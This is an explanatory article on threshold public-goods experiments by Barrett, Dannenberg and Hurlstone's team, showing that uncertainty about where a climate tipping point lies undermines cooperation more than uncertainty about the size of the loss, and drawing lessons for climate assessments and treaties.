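Cash and colleagues said that an assessment must address the question that officials face. Laboratory games suggest that when a threat has a tipping point, the most important question is where that point lies. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that players cooperated about as well when they did not know how large the loss would be as when they did, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger began.

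Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe the rules of that experiment. Ten players each have €20 at stake and €11 to spend on protection. Each can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip contributed pays each player €0.05. If the group falls short of the threshold, each player loses €15. Players announce non-binding proposals and pledges, then decide once how much to contribute.

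If the threshold is 150 chips, an equal share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which together cost €6. A player who expects the other nine to contribute their shares should do the same, because €6 then prevents a loss of €15. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that in such a situation "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about the loss changes little, because paying €6 would still make sense if the loss could be €10 or €20.

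Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. One more chip raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. Its buyer gets about €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the higher chance of success and the €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten players together would get €2 from the chip, but each does better by leaving the purchase to somebody else. In general, if the possible thresholds span W chips, the buyer gets 15/W + 0.05 euros, which exceeds the €1 price only if W is below about 16.

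| Possible threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150, known | Decisive if the others do their part | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be an impressive scientific achievement, but it saved none of the groups. The 40% figure is rough because each version had only ten groups.

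Governments make many decisions over the years and learn as they go, but a game with a single decision leaves this out. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore had 240 people in Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after the fifth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

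| What the players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. More groups succeeded, but the increase was not statistically significant, again with only ten groups per version. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although an equal share was $22 per player. As uncertainty grew, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and gave less than they had pledged.

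*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, an earlier experiment that used two of the same versions, found that uncertainty was most harmful when players did not know how likely each threshold was. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, other studies have found no significant difference between games with known odds and games with unknown odds.

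These games suggest that, in an assessment, locating the point where danger begins is more useful than refining estimates of the damage beyond it, and that somewhat narrowing the range of possible thresholds may not change what governments do. Narrowing it enough to change their decisions would be difficult. Hurlstone and colleagues stress that science has not identified 2°C as the point where climate change becomes dangerous. Barrett told Climate Central, an American climate news organization, that uncertainty about the threshold can never fall to near zero. Only research can narrow the range, so having more governments approve a summary would not help.

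The players also differed from governments in that they had equal stakes and none of them gained from the danger. An oil exporter, for example, may lose more from a remedy than from the threat. Governments can also act without a known threshold. The United States cut CFCs without knowing how much chlorine the ozone layer could take, because the expected benefits far exceeded the costs even if it acted alone.

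Communication can help when the threshold stays uncertain. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did better when members signaled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. Hurlstone and colleagues describe two other games, with known thresholds, in which other measures helped. In one, far more groups avoided the loss when rich players who had contributed nothing could announce that they would make up for it. In the other, an interim target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final target.

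Governments can also write a known threshold into a treaty, as they did with the Montreal Protocol's consumption requirement. The largest consumers could then see that the treaty depended on them, however uncertain the science was.
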